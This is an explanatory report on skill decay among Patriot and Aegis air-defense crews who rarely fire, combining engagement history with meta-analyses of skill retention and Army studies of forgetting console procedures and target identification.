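# Skill decay among air-defense crews who rarely engage manually

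## What Patriot and Aegis crews do, and how seldom they fire

Patriot and Aegis are U.S. air-defense systems. The Army's Patriot fires missiles from trailers on land, and the Navy's Aegis fires them from cruisers and destroyers. In both, computers do most of the work of finding a target, tracking it and guiding a missile to it, while a small crew monitors them from consoles. The crew gives orders and acts as a safeguard, because the computers sometimes mistake a friendly aircraft for an enemy missile. But for about thirty years after the 1991 Gulf War, most of these crews never fired at a real target, and the worry is that they lose the ability to step in well. Psychologists call the partial or complete loss of a skill after a period without use "skill decay."

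*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) calls the crew's job supervisory control, the standard term. The system acts by itself, while people set its limits, watch it and step in when they judge it necessary. In a manual engagement, by contrast, the crew itself identifies the target, decides whether to fire and orders the shot, even if computers guide the missile. Much of the case for worrying comes from Hawley, an engineering psychologist with more than 35 years of experience on Patriot and similar weapons, who led the Army's work on crew vigilance after Patriot batteries shot down two friendly jets in 2003.

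### Patriot: three seats and two modes

The Army fielded Patriot in January 1984. Upgrades from 1988 onward added a limited ability to hit short-range ballistic missiles, and today's batteries also defend against cruise missiles and drones. Trevithick (2025) reports in *Overstretched U.S. Army Patriot Air Defense Force To Grow By A Quarter* that each battery has a radar and up to eight launchers, and that three to five batteries make up most of a battalion.

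The people who fight the battery sit in a van, the engagement control station, which has three seats. Graves, Blankenbeckler and Stallings (2017), in *Enhancing Fire Control Decision-Making with the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer*, describe who fills them:

- The tactical control officer, usually a lieutenant or a warrant officer, runs the crew, protects friendly aircraft in the sector, keeps up voice contact with higher headquarters and normally makes the decision to fire.
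- The tactical control assistant, on paper a sergeant or staff sergeant, brings the launchers from standby to readiness and presses the "engage" switch. The assistant also keeps track of missiles fired and missiles left.
- The communications operator handles reports and keeps the log. This soldier belongs to the signal trades and is not, strictly, an air defender, but often reminds the other two of things they have missed.

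Graves and colleagues saw crews in the units that were more junior than they are on paper. Specialists, who rank below sergeants, sat in the assistant's seat, and in one unit a private in the second-lowest enlisted grade routinely did. A battery must keep at least two certified crews, and running around the clock in eight-hour shifts can require three.

The three do not act alone. A battalion headquarters coordinates the batteries, and when Hawley wrote, the Air Force held the authority to approve any Patriot shot. David Shank, a retired colonel who commanded a Patriot battalion, described the same chain in a March 2026 interview, TWZ's *Retired Patriot Battalion Commander On The Challenges Of Defeating Iran's Barrages*. He said a decision maker higher up directs a lower echelon to engage a particular target. Saying that "the crew decides" is therefore a simplification. Often the crew contributes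 by noticing that a track looks wrong, saying so quickly, and holding or aborting the shot.

How much time the crew has to decide depends on the mode. In semi-automatic mode, the computers detect and classify the object and support the engagement, but no missile launches until the operator authorizes it. In automatic mode, the system fires unless the operator stops it. In both modes, the operator can still abort a missile in flight. Automatic mode is also risky when a battery's launchers are on standby, because nothing happens until someone brings a launcher to readiness, and then a missile may launch at once.

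According to Hawley, the logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an anti-ballistic-missile system of the early 1970s designed for nuclear war at the edge of space, where no airliners were expected. Patriot works lower down, in crowded airspace where targets can be ambiguous. Hawley's early studies supported the view that the mode was too "brittle" for use against aircraft because it handled unusual cases badly, and the Army at first told units not to use it. In 1991, Iraq fired Scud ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for a person to work through each step, so crews switched to automatic, and the mode stayed in use. Hawley objects that it is close to all-or-nothing, since operators have few points at which they can influence an engagement once it is under way.

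### Aegis: a room full of people and a set of rules

The Navy built Aegis for a different problem, many anti-ship missiles arriving at almost the same moment, which its weapons of the 1950s and 1960s could not handle, Rear Admiral Tom Druggan said in *Maritime Security Dialogue*, a talk at the Washington think tank CSIS. Aegis is a single automated system that runs from detection to kill, built around a radar that can track more than 100 targets, according to the U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* fact file. According to NAVSEA, the Navy command that builds and maintains ships, the radar detects a threat, computers merge the data from several sensors into one track, operators select a weapon, and the system calculates the timing and the intercept point before the missile launches.

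The crew works in the ship's combat information center. Ziezulewicz (2025) reports in *Red Sea Attacks Are Testing Combat Information Centers Aboard U.S. Navy Warships* that 10 to 20 sailors are there at any time, led by a tactical action officer. Some handle the air battle, while others listen for enemy radars or watch for surface ships and submarines. FAS's *Division Officer Training*, an older Navy text, describes how the crew builds the air picture. Separate sailors detect and follow air and surface contacts, an identification operator labels them, and a tracking supervisor oversees this work and reports to the ship's weapons coordinator. Job titles have changed over the years, but the division of labor matters for skill decay because no one person performs the whole engagement. A ship can have a practiced missile operator and a rusty identification operator on the same watch.

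How much Aegis does by itself depends on rules that the Navy calls doctrine statements. Operators enter these rules in advance, and the system takes a specified action when a track meets a rule's conditions. The action can range from marking the track for attention to launching a missile. This gives finer control than Patriot's switch between two modes. It also moves some of the human judgment earlier, because whoever writes the rule decides what a threat will look like without the pressure of an engagement. The watch on duty then has to notice when something meets the conditions but is not a threat.

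Two aids help crews of both systems tell friend from enemy. Identification friend or foe (IFF) is a radio query that a friendly aircraft's transponder answers with a coded reply, though a missing reply may only mean that the transponder is broken. Link 16 is an encrypted radio network over which ships, aircraft and ground batteries share their tracks and the identities assigned to them.

Neither aid settles every case. A former destroyer captain told Ziezulewicz that an unknown track over the Red Sea at 10,000 feet, doing 340 knots toward the carrier, is probably a returning Navy fighter. But an enemy drone may fly the same bearing at a somewhat lower altitude, and the radar or the sailors can then swap the two tracks. So the watch selects the track and queries it again to check. The captain said this is hard with a couple of aircraft and very hard with fifteen aircraft plus missiles and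 drones. Link 16 can add to the difficulty because one participant can force an identity onto a track over another's objection.

### How often crews fired, 1991 to 2023

Patriot first fired at ballistic missiles in 1991. In the Iraq war of 2003, US batteries carried out 11 engagements. Graves and colleagues count nine as successful; the other two were against friendly jets. US batteries next fired almost nineteen years later, on 24 January 2022, at two missiles that Yemen's Houthi movement had launched at Al Dhafra Air Base in the United Arab Emirates. Anderson, El Sirgany and colleagues reported in *US, UAE intercept Houthi ballistic missiles over Abu Dhabi* that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, called it the first US Patriot firing since April 2003. A second firing followed a week later. According to Air Force Times (2022), early reports indicated that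 Emirati missiles had hit the target before the American ones arrived.

The crews still deployed during those years. Shank dates the rotation of Patriot battalions through the Gulf to the mid-to-late 2000s, and he took his own to Qatar and Bahrain in 2013. A soldier who enlisted in the summer of 2003 could have served eighteen years, done several tours within range of Iranian missiles, and retired before any American battery fired in combat again.

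The Navy's record has no such clean gap, but it allows a rough ceiling on how often ships fired. Task & Purpose's *In 15 months, the Navy fired more air defense missiles* cites Bryan Clark, a retired Navy commander at the Hudson Institute, as saying that the service used more missiles for air defense between October 2023 and January 2025 than in all the previous years since the 1991 war. *Navy Just Revealed Tally Of Surface-To-Air Missiles Fired* (Ziezulewicz, 2025) breaks down the surface fleet commander's count for those months: 120 SM-2s, 80 SM-6s and 20 missiles of two other types, or 220 in total. If Clark is right, the fleet had fired fewer than 220 in the previous 32 years or so, or under seven a year. Spread over some eighty cruisers and destroyers, that is less than one missile per ship every twelve years. This estimate is crude because fleet size has varied, and the ceiling would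 be higher if Clark was also counting missiles fired by aircraft. Still, it would have to be far too low for a typical watch team to expect to fire in combat during one tour of duty.

### Which crews have fired since

On 19 October 2023 the destroyer USS Carney spent ten hours shooting down 15 drones and four cruise missiles launched by the Houthis. The crew had trained for this, but "we had never done anything like this before," a gunner's mate said afterwards. Task & Purpose reports that Carney went on to 51 engagements in that deployment. Over the next fifteen months Navy ships, aircraft and submarines engaged more than 400 Houthi drones and missiles. In CSIS's *Operations in the Red Sea*, Rear Admiral Pyle said he thought the Navy had seen nothing like it since probably the Second World War.

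In June 2025, five destroyers in the eastern Mediterranean helped defend Israel by intercepting Iranian ballistic missiles (Military Times, 2025). On 23 June, Iran attacked Al Udeid Air Base in Qatar. Commanders had evacuated everyone except 44 soldiers with two Patriot systems. The soldiers, aged 21 to 28 according to Fox News, fought what the chairman of the Joint Chiefs believed to be the largest single Patriot engagement in US history. Some of the crews had come from posts in South Korea and Japan (American Legion, 2025).

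The war that began on 28 February 2026 was larger still. By late summer, the Army command responsible for air defense in the Middle East had shot down more than 1,200 missiles and drones in 14 months, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Army's Air Defense Focus Shifts*. Patriot did not account for all of these, but the same article cites an estimate that the stock of Patriot interceptors fell from 2,330 before the war to about 800 by late July. That would be a drop of roughly 1,500 missiles, compared with 11 engagements in the entire 2003 war.

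*After 40 days of combat, Navy destroyer returns home* (Hlad, 2026) describes the destroyer USS Frank E. Petersen Jr. fending off scores of Iranian missiles and drones. In May, Iranian forces attacked three more destroyers in the Strait of Hormuz with missiles, drones and small boats, according to CENTCOM (2026). USS Spruance shot down 12 drones and four cruise missiles on its 2026 deployment, according to *US Navy destroyer downs 12 drones, 4 missiles in Middle East* (Bahtic, 2026). It had already shot down 13 drones and missiles on its 2024 deployment.

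Some American air-defense crews now fire, but many still never do. Chuck Hill's CG Blog (2026), an unofficial source, counted 23 destroyers in the operation against Iran in early March, out of about 82 destroyers and cruisers in the Navy. More than two-thirds of those ships were therefore not involved, though later rotations will have brought in others. In the Army, Trevithick reported in July 2025 that 14 Patriot battalions were available, of which three belonged to the Pacific and one to Europe, while a battalion in the Middle East had been there for close to 500 days. Deployments have since spread. Ravid (2026), in *Scoop*, reported in October that the United States had sent more Patriots to protect Saudi and Qatari energy sites, and The Jerusalem Post's *US deploys Patriot system in Israel amid preparations for Iran strikes* describes another system on its way from Texas. The number of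 crews that have fired is not public.

Counting the ships and battalions that have fought also overstates how much experience individual crews have. If a battery with three crews is attacked once in a month, only one crew may be on shift. Hawley found that Patriot operators do not stay in hands-on jobs long enough to become truly proficient, and the former destroyer captain said it would be "a miracle" to keep one team together from basic training through to deployment. Spruance has fought twice, but some of the sailors at its consoles in 2026 may well have been fighting for the first time. Firing at a ballistic missile in automatic mode is also not a manual engagement, so a crew can come home with a dozen kills and little practice in deciding whether a doubtful track is an enemy.

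### The argument from skill decay

Hawley warns that operators who get less and less hands-on experience may lose basic proficiency, as has happened to pilots who lean too much on the autopilot. Spelled out for air-defense crews, the argument has four premises:

1. Unused skills fade.
2. Engagement skills are of the kind that fades quickly.
3. Supervising automation does not exercise them.
4. Crews once had these skills, and their loss shows in real engagements.

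Hence crews who rarely engage will intervene badly when the automation errs.

Each step of this argument is plausible but can fail. Crews who never fire still drill, so the relevant gap is the time since they last practiced, which may be weeks even where the last real shot was decades ago. Engagement also involves different skills, which need not fade at the same speed. Bringing launchers to readiness is a sequence of actions, while doubting a radar track is a judgment. A quiet watch might preserve some skills but not others.

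The claim that crews once had the skills is the easiest to overlook. A crew that shoots down a friendly aircraft, as Patriot crews did in 2003 and the cruiser USS Gettysburg did in December 2024, may never have learned the skills it seems to have lost. If a lieutenant never learned to question the display, the crew needs better initial training rather than refresher training, which restores what people used to know.

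Defenders of current practice also argue that crews can prevent the decay by training with simulators, simulated targets fed to their own consoles, exercises and live firing at ranges. Some evidence supports them. An officer from Carney said that the crew fell back on every training experience it had before deployment, and Shank credits decades of rehearsal for how well he thinks Patriot crews have done against Iran. Hawley is less sure, because skilled intervention matters most in extreme situations, which he thinks are the hardest to reproduce in a simulator.

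## What skill decay is and how fast it runs

Psychologists have tested whether unused skills fade since the early 1900s, on tasks from typing to surgery, and have found that on average they do. How fast they fade is much less certain, partly because the loss is hard to measure.

*A Comparison of Individual and Team Skill Acquisition, Retention (Decay), and Reacquisition* (Arthur, Naber and colleagues, 2025) defines skill decay as an observed drop in acquired skills or knowledge after a period of nonuse. The word "observed" matters because researchers see only how someone does on a test and infer the state of the skill from that.

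### How researchers measure the loss

In the usual experiment, researchers train people on a task, often to a set standard, and test them. The trainees then go without practice for a period called the retention interval and take the test again. Most studies compare each group's second result with its first, without a control group.

Different studies score performance in seconds, errors, points or inches from a golf hole. To put them all on one scale, researchers divide the change in the average score by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread around the average:

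effect size = (average at retest − average at end of training) ÷ standard deviation

If crews average 80 points on an identification test when they finish training, with a standard deviation of 10, and average 75 points six months later, the effect size is −5 ÷ 10, or −0.5, which is a loss of half a standard deviation. By convention, an effect size of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

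This scale depends on how much people's scores vary, a weakness that matters for military crews. If training brings everyone to nearly the same score, so that the standard deviation is 2 points, the same five-point drop becomes a loss of 2.5 standard deviations. In some studies everyone trained to exactly the same level, leaving no spread to divide by, so *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023) used the spread at the retest instead. An effect size also doesn't measure whether people are still good enough at the job. A crew could lose a full standard deviation and remain competent, or lose a quarter of one and fall below the skill needed in a real attack.

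### The older estimates

For many years the best-known figures came from *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998), a meta-analysis, which is a study that statistically combines the results of earlier ones. The researchers drew 189 data points from 53 articles and dropped 11 as outliers. Their main finding was that skill loss grows from about zero just after training to 1.4 standard deviations after more than a year without use.

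They also wrote that the average person would then perform at "less than 92% of their performance level" before the gap. That looks like a slip, because on a bell curve, a person 1.4 standard deviations below the average scores lower than about 92 percent of people. The average person after a year would therefore do worse than about 92 percent of those who had just finished training, but the number of points lost would depend on the test.

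The detailed results are also less consistent than the headline result suggests. Tatel later repeated the calculation for tasks that involve physical movement, using the same method and studies published up to 1998. The table shows losses in standard deviations, with the number of data points in brackets.

| Time without practice | 1998 analysis, all kinds of skill | Tatel's repeat, movement tasks scored for accuracy |
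|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 days | 1.01 (89) | 0.13 (91) |
| 8 to 14 days | 1.52 (13) | 0.75 (9) |
| 15 to 28 days | 0.93 (19) | 0.66 (14) |
| 29 to 90 days | 0.65 (33) | 0.71 (67) |
| 91 to 180 days | 1.39 (7) | 0.18 (2) |
| 181 to 365 days | 1.03 (11) | 1.12 (6) |
| More than 365 days | 1.27 (3) | 2.51 (7) |

The rows in the 1998 column come from different studies of different tasks, so they don't trace one group's forgetting over time. Read that way, they would imply that people lose more in the second week than in a whole year, which can't be right. About half the data points have gaps of a week or less. The figure for more than a year rests on only three data points, and it is 1.27 in the detailed results rather than the 1.4 in the abstract.

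The best-supported difference between the columns is in the first week, where each has about 90 data points. The 1998 analysis shows a loss of 1.01 standard deviations, and the other column shows 0.13. Tatel suggests that the choice of tasks may explain the difference. The 1998 analysis included tasks like memorizing nonsense syllables, which people may forget within days, and 88 percent of its data came from laboratory studies. Its first-week figure probably comes partly from students who forgot nonsense syllables, so it may not show how much skill soldiers lose in a week.

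A later meta-analysis by Wang and colleagues, which Tatel also discusses, combined 111 effects from 35 manuscripts on training relevant to organizations. It found an average loss of 0.38, compared with 0.95 in the 1998 meta-analysis. For gaps of more than a day, losses ranged from 0.24 to 0.84, with no clear linear relation to the length of the gap. The later analysis had no data on gaps longer than 180 days, and it shares only eight articles with the 1998 one. The two averages therefore mostly describe different tasks and gaps, and neither is much help in estimating skill loss in a crew that goes a year without practice.

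### The 2025 estimate

In *Procedural skill retention and decay*, Tatel and Ackerman (2025) analyzed 1,344 effect sizes from 457 reports. Their analysis grew out of Tatel's dissertation, for which a team screened 20,379 sources.

Tatel and Ackerman estimated the loss per month by fitting a straight line to study results, relating the size of the loss to the length of the gap. Earlier researchers had sorted studies into bins such as "29 to 90 days." Performance fell by 0.08 standard deviations a month for accuracy (such as errors or percent correct), and by 0.06 for both speed and scores that mix speed and accuracy.

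The next table combines these results with details from the dissertation. All losses and gains are in standard deviations, and brackets show 95 percent confidence intervals.

| | Accuracy | Speed | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect sizes behind the line | 829 | 267 | 180 |
| Loss at the start of the line | 0.25 (0.19 to 0.31) | 0.14 (0.03 to 0.24) | 0.58 (0.44 to 0.73) |
| Further loss per month | 0.08 (0.06 to 0.10) | 0.06 (0.02 to 0.11) | 0.06 (0.04 to 0.09) |
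| Predicted loss after 6 months | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Predicted loss after 12 months | 1.18 | 0.90 | 1.33 |
| Average gain from training | 1.49 | 1.89 | 2.47 |
| Half of that gain gone after | 6.5 months | 13 months | 11 months |
| Differences between studies that time explains | 14% | 5% | 15% |

Tatel estimated how long the benefit of training lasts by subtracting the predicted loss from the gain made during training. For accuracy, training adds 1.49 standard deviations and six months without use removes 0.72, so about half is left. If the trends continue, the whole gain disappears after roughly 15 months for accuracy, 27 for speed and 30 for mixed scores. These last figures are shaky because the three kinds of score come from different mixes of tasks (150 of the 180 mixed results are medical or dental), and the tasks with the largest gains may be the ones that beginners find hardest.

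The bottom row of the table matters most for applying these rates to a particular crew. The length of the gap explains only 14 percent of the real differences between studies in how much accuracy people lose. The rest comes from the task, the training, the people and how researchers ran the test.

The line puts the average loss in accuracy after six months at 0.72, and Tatel estimated that the true losses scatter around the line with a standard deviation of 0.65. If the scatter follows a bell curve, about 95 percent of tasks and groups would fall between a loss of 2.0 and a gain of 0.55. Few people improve at a skill by not practicing it for six months, so some of this scatter must be measurement error. Even so, the loss of 0.08 a month is an average over very different cases.

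The straight line is also partly Tatel's choice. Curves fitted the accuracy data better, but they implied that people who had stopped practicing would at some point start to improve again, so Tatel rejected them as unjustifiable. That is reasonable, but it means the dissertation's conclusion that skills decline linearly with time is stronger than the data support.

### What these rates would mean for a crew

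At 0.08 standard deviations a month, an average crew that gets no practice after training loses 0.48 standard deviations in six months and 0.96 in twelve. If scores follow a bell curve, the crew would fall from the 50th percentile of freshly trained crews to about the 32nd after six months and the 17th after a year.

This calculation uses only the slope of Tatel's line and leaves out its starting loss of 0.25. Including that loss raises the predicted losses to 0.72 and 1.18, which correspond to about the 24th and 12th percentiles.

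Whether the starting loss belongs in the estimate depends on what causes it. People may lose some skill quickly in the first few days. A straight line can't show that early drop, so it would start lower instead. In that case the loss is real and should be included. But Tatel also analyzed 39 accuracy results separately, because their effect sizes came from different formulas. Their slope was much the same, at 0.07 a month, but their starting loss was only 0.07 and could easily have been zero. Tatel suspects that people had more chance to relearn the task during those tests, but with so few results, it is hard to tell.

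The disputed starting loss matters most for crews who practice often. After one month without practice, the quoted monthly rate alone would put the average crew at the 47th percentile, a very small decline. Including the starting loss would put it at the 37th, so for a crew that drills every month, the starting loss makes more difference than the monthly rate.

These percentiles show how a crew ranks against other crews, not how often a crew at the 17th percentile would shoot at the wrong aircraft.

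### Why the measured loss can mislead

A retest with many trials mixes the skill people have kept with what they relearn during the test. In 1906 the researcher Swift published an experiment on himself in which he practiced typing for 50 days, stopped for just over two years, and then retrained for 11 days. Swift and others who ran such experiments found that they usually could not match their old performance at first, but that relearning took much less time than learning had. If someone misses the first putt by two feet and sinks the next nine, the average of all ten looks fine even though the first putt was poor.

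A 2025 experiment by Arthur and colleagues measured skill decay in 81 students after an average break of 73 days. The students had trained in teams of three, for five hours over two days, on a computer simulation in which helicopters, boats and rig workers respond to an explosion on an oil rig. When they worked alone, their average score fell from 141 points at the end of training to 86 on their first ten-minute mission back, a loss of about 0.7 standard deviations. By their third solo mission in the same session it had risen to 162, higher than before the break. Averaging the three missions would have hidden most of the loss.

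The team results show the same thing more clearly. Ten of the teams began their return session with a team mission and scored 93 points lower than at the end of training. In the other 17 teams, each member first did one mission alone, handling all three roles. Those teams then scored only 35 points lower. The groups were small, but ten minutes of solo practice seems to have removed more than half of the loss.

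An air-defense crew may not get those ten minutes. USS Carney fought for ten hours on its first day in action, and its crew could have relearned a good deal in that time, but a crew deciding about a single doubtful track gets only one attempt. The right measure of decay for that crew is performance on the first attempt after the gap, which many studies don't report. Tatel used first-attempt scores wherever they were available. Even so, 378 of the 1,352 effect sizes in the dissertation showed an improvement after the gap, and 122 of those came after gaps of more than a week. Relearning during the test probably explains some of these improvements, which would mean the average decay rates are too low.

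Relearning during the test may also distort comparisons between tasks. Arthur and colleagues point out that a fair test of a complex task has to run longer, which gives people more time to get used to the task again. Complex skills can then look more durable than they are. Ackerman and Tatel (2024), in *Resolving problems with the skill retention literature*, examined the problem directly by testing 150 people on four tasks, two of them versions of air traffic control, with a one-month gap. They found that different ways of measuring and analyzing the results led to biased conclusions about decay, especially where people were relearning.

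*People trade speed for accuracy.* A rusty operator may slow down and check everything twice. The error rate then stays the same while the time gets worse, so a study that records only errors finds no decay. People may also rush on the retest and make more mistakes without having lost any skill. Combining speed and accuracy into one score doesn't solve this, because it hides which of the two has changed.

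Where studies measured both speed and accuracy, Tatel found that the losses in each had a correlation of only 0.16, so one is a poor guide to the other. Accuracy fell by 0.08 more per month when experimenters had asked people to be fast, or both fast and accurate, than when they had asked for accuracy alone. Laboratory instructions are unlikely to change how quickly a skill fades, and Tatel thinks the difference mostly reflects what people were trying to do. Air defense requires both speed and accuracy, and a crew that identifies every track correctly but takes thirty seconds longer may be too late against a ballistic missile.

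People in retention studies sometimes practice between training and the final test. Medical students, for example, may have access to a simulator, and researchers do not always ask whether they used it. An earlier retest is also practice. In studies that reported some opportunity to perform the task during the gap, accuracy fell by 0.06 a month less than in the others, a large difference compared with the average rate of 0.08. This suggests that complete disuse may cause faster decay than the average figures show, because some practice went unreported. It also suggests that those figures overstate decay for crews who drill occasionally.

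Predictions of skill decay over a year or more depend on a small number of studies. Tatel counted 493 retention intervals in the main set of studies. Of these, 44 percent were shorter than a week, 29 were longer than six months and only 14 were longer than a year. Tatel left two extreme cases of five and ten years out of the regression, so the monthly rates are based on gaps of at most two years.

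A 2021 review by the nonprofit research organization MITRE describes one of the rare long experiments on skill decay. Researchers gave 465 male students either one hour or eight hours of practice at tracking a target, then tested them after gaps of one day to two years. The students kept less of the skill as the gap grew. After two years, those with eight hours of practice did no better than those with one. If that carries over to soldiers, longer initial training would not protect a skill indefinitely.

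Another reason for caution about the monthly rate is that the steady decline with time comes mainly from published studies. Unpublished work, such as theses and technical reports, showed a larger average loss of accuracy (0.53 against 0.35), but the loss grew more slowly as the gap got longer, by 0.09 less a month. Tatel judges that publication bias is unlikely to have changed the results much, and the difference may come from weaker study designs. The finding still makes it harder to apply the rate to the military, whose own research often appears as technical reports.

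Most of these problems make decay look smaller than it is, but not all. About a third of the accuracy results come from laboratory tasks, where skill faded faster than in real-world ones, which raises the average estimate of decay. Picking a corrected number would therefore be rash. The premise that losses grow with time is better supported, because it holds for accuracy, speed and mixed scores in a much larger body of evidence than was available in 1998.

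### From hands to judgment

Tatel and Ackerman studied only skills that involve physical action. In the dissertation, Tatel excluded tests in which people recite the steps of a procedure or pick an answer from a list. A sergeant who brings launchers from standby to readiness is using the kind of skill they studied. When a lieutenant doubts the computer's label for a track and says so, the important skill is judgment, which falls outside their research. Applying 0.08 a month to that judgment is an inference, and it could overstate or understate the decay, since skills for different kinds of task fade at different speeds.

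Even the physical part of the job only loosely resembles the tasks studied. Just 8 percent of the accuracy results come from military or transportation tasks, and most of the others come from medicine, sports and the laboratory.

The task in this research most like an engagement is probably the command-and-control simulation, in which people watch a screen, direct several units and decide what to deal with first. Students in the oil-rig experiment, which used such a simulation, lost about 0.7 standard deviations in about ten weeks. In an earlier experiment by Arthur's group, on another command-and-control task, individuals lost only 0.11 standard deviations and teams 0.12 over eight weeks. The researchers attributed these small losses to the task's complexity. The oil-rig loss was about six times as large, although the tasks were of the same general type and both gaps lasted about two months.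 Until someone runs such a test on working Patriot or Aegis crews and scores their first attempt after the gap, any monthly rate for the decay of engagement judgment is a guess.

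## Which parts of an engagement are forgotten first

The argument's second premise is that engagement skills fade quickly, which is true of some of them. Soldiers forget memorized sequences of steps within weeks when nothing prompts them, although they relearn them fast. The ability to judge what a target is also faded in most of the tests that come close to measuring it, but those tests are few, and some of the people who took them had never learned to judge well.

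### One engagement, step by step

Suppose Patriot's computers label a fast, descending track as an incoming missile, but it is a friendly jet flying home with a broken transponder. In semi-automatic mode, the crew would go through roughly the steps below. An Aegis watch divides similar work among more people.

| Step | What the crew has to do | Main kind of skill |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the track | Pick it out while keeping an eye on everything else | Cognitive |
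| Question the label | Compare its speed, height and course with what a missile would do | Cognitive |
| Check its identity | Query the transponder, compare the track with planned flights, ask headquarters | Procedural and teamwork |
| Decide | Weigh the risk of killing a friendly pilot against the risk of letting a missile through | Cognitive, and teamwork where headquarters must approve |
| Bring launchers to readiness | Carry out a set sequence at the console | Procedural |
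| Press the "engage" switch | Act on the order at the right moment | Procedural |
| Hold fire or abort | Take in late information, speak up and stop the shot | Cognitive and teamwork |

The labels are approximate. Aborting a missile takes a short action at the console, but first someone has to take in a late report, reverse a decision and tell the person at the switch in time. Noticing a track also depends on staying alert through hours when little happens, which is a separate problem from forgetting.

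In automatic mode, with the launchers ready, the crew still has to notice problems, question and check the system's decisions, and abort engagements when necessary. Most of this work is cognitive, so a crew's usefulness depends more on its judgment as it relies more on automatic mode.

### Movements, lists and manuals

The 1998 meta-analysis found that people retain physical skills better than cognitive ones, and that they lose less skill on tasks scored for speed than on tasks scored for accuracy. On that basis, crews should retain the launcher sequence and the switch best and lose the skill of questioning a label first, because that step mainly requires accuracy.

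Console work takes little physical skill, so an operator is more likely to forget which control comes next than how to press a switch. *The Training, Retention, and Assessment of Digital Skills* (Goodwin, 2006) places skill with military computer systems nearer the cognitive end of a scale from motor to cognitive, because moving a pointer or touching a screen requires little motor skill. It also cites research on pilots, whose memory for cockpit procedures can decay to unsafe levels within weeks if they stop training.

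Military researchers often make a different distinction, between procedures made of separate steps and continuous control, such as steering or keeping a sight on a moving target. Litton Mellonics, a contractor that reviewed this research for the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, reports that people forget procedures over days, weeks or months, but forget little of a continuous movement even over months or years. One reason may be that a driver who drifts sees the error at once and corrects it, while a soldier who skips a step may notice nothing wrong until the end of the sequence. The difference is one of degree, though. In tests on a simulated spacecraft, pilots' performance of procedures fell sharply after one month, but their control of the craft also fell sharply after three.

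By this rule, the skill of bringing launchers to readiness fades fast, whereas the 1998 finding on physical skills would suggest that it fades slowly. The rule about procedures fits the task better. It also implies that the job involves almost none of the most durable kind of skill, because computers steer the missile and the crew controls almost nothing by hand.

How fast crews forget a procedure depends heavily on what help is available. The Army trained 79 gunners on Chaparral, a short-range air-defense missile, until they performed six tasks perfectly. When they were retested on reaching their units in Europe, an average of 50 days later, their scores had not fallen significantly, according to Litton Mellonics. In a follow-up within the units, trainers made soldiers work from the technical manual, and scores declined only slightly over four months. The researchers concluded that soldiers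 who used the manual stayed highly proficient. This is more encouraging for tasks such as setting up equipment than for anything a crew has to do in the seconds before a missile arrives.

### What soldiers forgot on command computers

The Army has tested memory for console procedures most closely on its commanders' computers. In *Retention of Selected FBCB2 Operating Skills*, Goodwin, Leibrecht and colleagues (2007) studied 54 infantry captains who had just finished a two-day course on FBCB2, a system that shows where units are and carries messages between them. The captains took a written test and performed 13 tasks on the computer, then repeated both eight weeks later without having used the system in between.

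The captains completed 72 percent of the hands-on tasks correctly at first and 62 percent on the retest. They also took longer on the retest, 35 minutes, up from 28. Their written test scores fell only slightly, from 40 to 38 percent.

A knowledge score of 40 percent leaves little room to fall, so it is weak evidence that knowledge lasts longer than procedures. The average also obscures changes in both directions on individual questions. The share of captains who knew the maximum size of a message dropped from 69 percent to 24, about what guessing among the four answers would produce. The share who knew what the line-of-sight tool calculates rose from 48 percent to 67. Soldiers can work out the purpose of such a tool by reasoning, but they have to memorize a message limit because the number is arbitrary.

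The hands-on losses were just as uneven. Only three of the 13 tasks declined significantly:

- placing and centering the user's own icon on the map, from 87 percent correct to 63
- creating a route, from 46 to 26
- creating a group of addresses, from 74 to 55

Within a task, captains tended to forget particular steps. For instance, most still knew how to name a route, but many forgot to leave it displayed. When Goodwin and colleagues gave credit for each part of a task, the score fell only from 78 percent to 73. For a launch sequence, the stricter score, which requires every step to be correct, is more relevant because one missed step can leave the launcher on standby.

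One error resembles accepting a wrong label from a computer. When captains searched for their commander's address, the system offered the deputy commander's instead. On the retest, eight captains sent a message to the wrong person because they hadn't checked the result. But 85 percent addressed that message correctly on both occasions, so this carelessness had probably been there from the start, and training to correct it would not really be a refresher.

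Goodwin and colleagues also describe a 1999 experiment by Sanders, which found much steeper losses on an older vehicle-mounted system. After 30 days, 52 percent fewer soldiers could pass a test on drawing map overlays, and 23 percent fewer could pass one on sending reports. Those soldiers were new to the system, and many had little computer experience, while 72 percent of the captains had used FBCB2 in combat. Sanders also counted people who dropped below a pass mark, which makes small losses look large. When the researchers looked at everyone's percent correct, message skills showed no significant decline.

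Results for a third system fall between the two. Bink, Wampler and Cage (2011), in *The Retention of Digital Skills*, retested 30 soldiers on a command-post computer an average of 37 days after a 24-hour course. Correct performance fell from 94 to 83 percent, and nine of the 18 skills declined significantly. The largest drop, from 94 to 74 percent, was in importing and displaying material that other users had shared. Bink and colleagues report that "Collaborate" skills faded most, but that group contained just two skills and each soldier performed them alone, so the result is weak evidence about how well people work together.

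Eight of the soldiers had used the system during the gap, seven of them only once, and they remembered no more than the others. This may not contradict Tatel's finding that accuracy fell more slowly where people had some chance to practice. With only eight people, Bink and colleagues could easily have missed a modest benefit, and one session may be too little practice to help.

### Telling what a target is

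In 1977 and 1978, the Army tested two skills in gunners who used Redeye, a shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missile. The gunners had to keep the weapon on a moving target in a simulator, and they took a paper test with 18 drawings. For each drawing, they had to identify the aircraft, work out how much of the sight's range ring it filled and choose what to do. They scored only if all three answers were right.

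Gunners' aim declined within months of training, even though aiming is continuous control, supposedly the durable kind of skill. Among 13 gunners whom the Army tested three times, the chance of a hit fell by about a fifth, from 0.78 at the end of training to 0.63 about three and a half months later. It recovered to 0.80 after ten months of training in their units. Among another 43 gunners, it fell from 0.78 to 0.68 in six months.

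On the drawings test, two groups of gunners scored 33 and 32 percent at the end of training, and 32 and 29 percent later in their units. The scores started low and hardly changed, so the gunners had never learned the task properly. Litton Mellonics instead concludes that they could not retain it, and classes it as a procedure because they had to memorize a grid of rules. Practice did not help much either. If scores kept rising in a straight line with practice, gunners would have needed 18 hours a month on this task alone to get 85 percent right, and they averaged fewer than 19 hours of Redeye training of all kinds.

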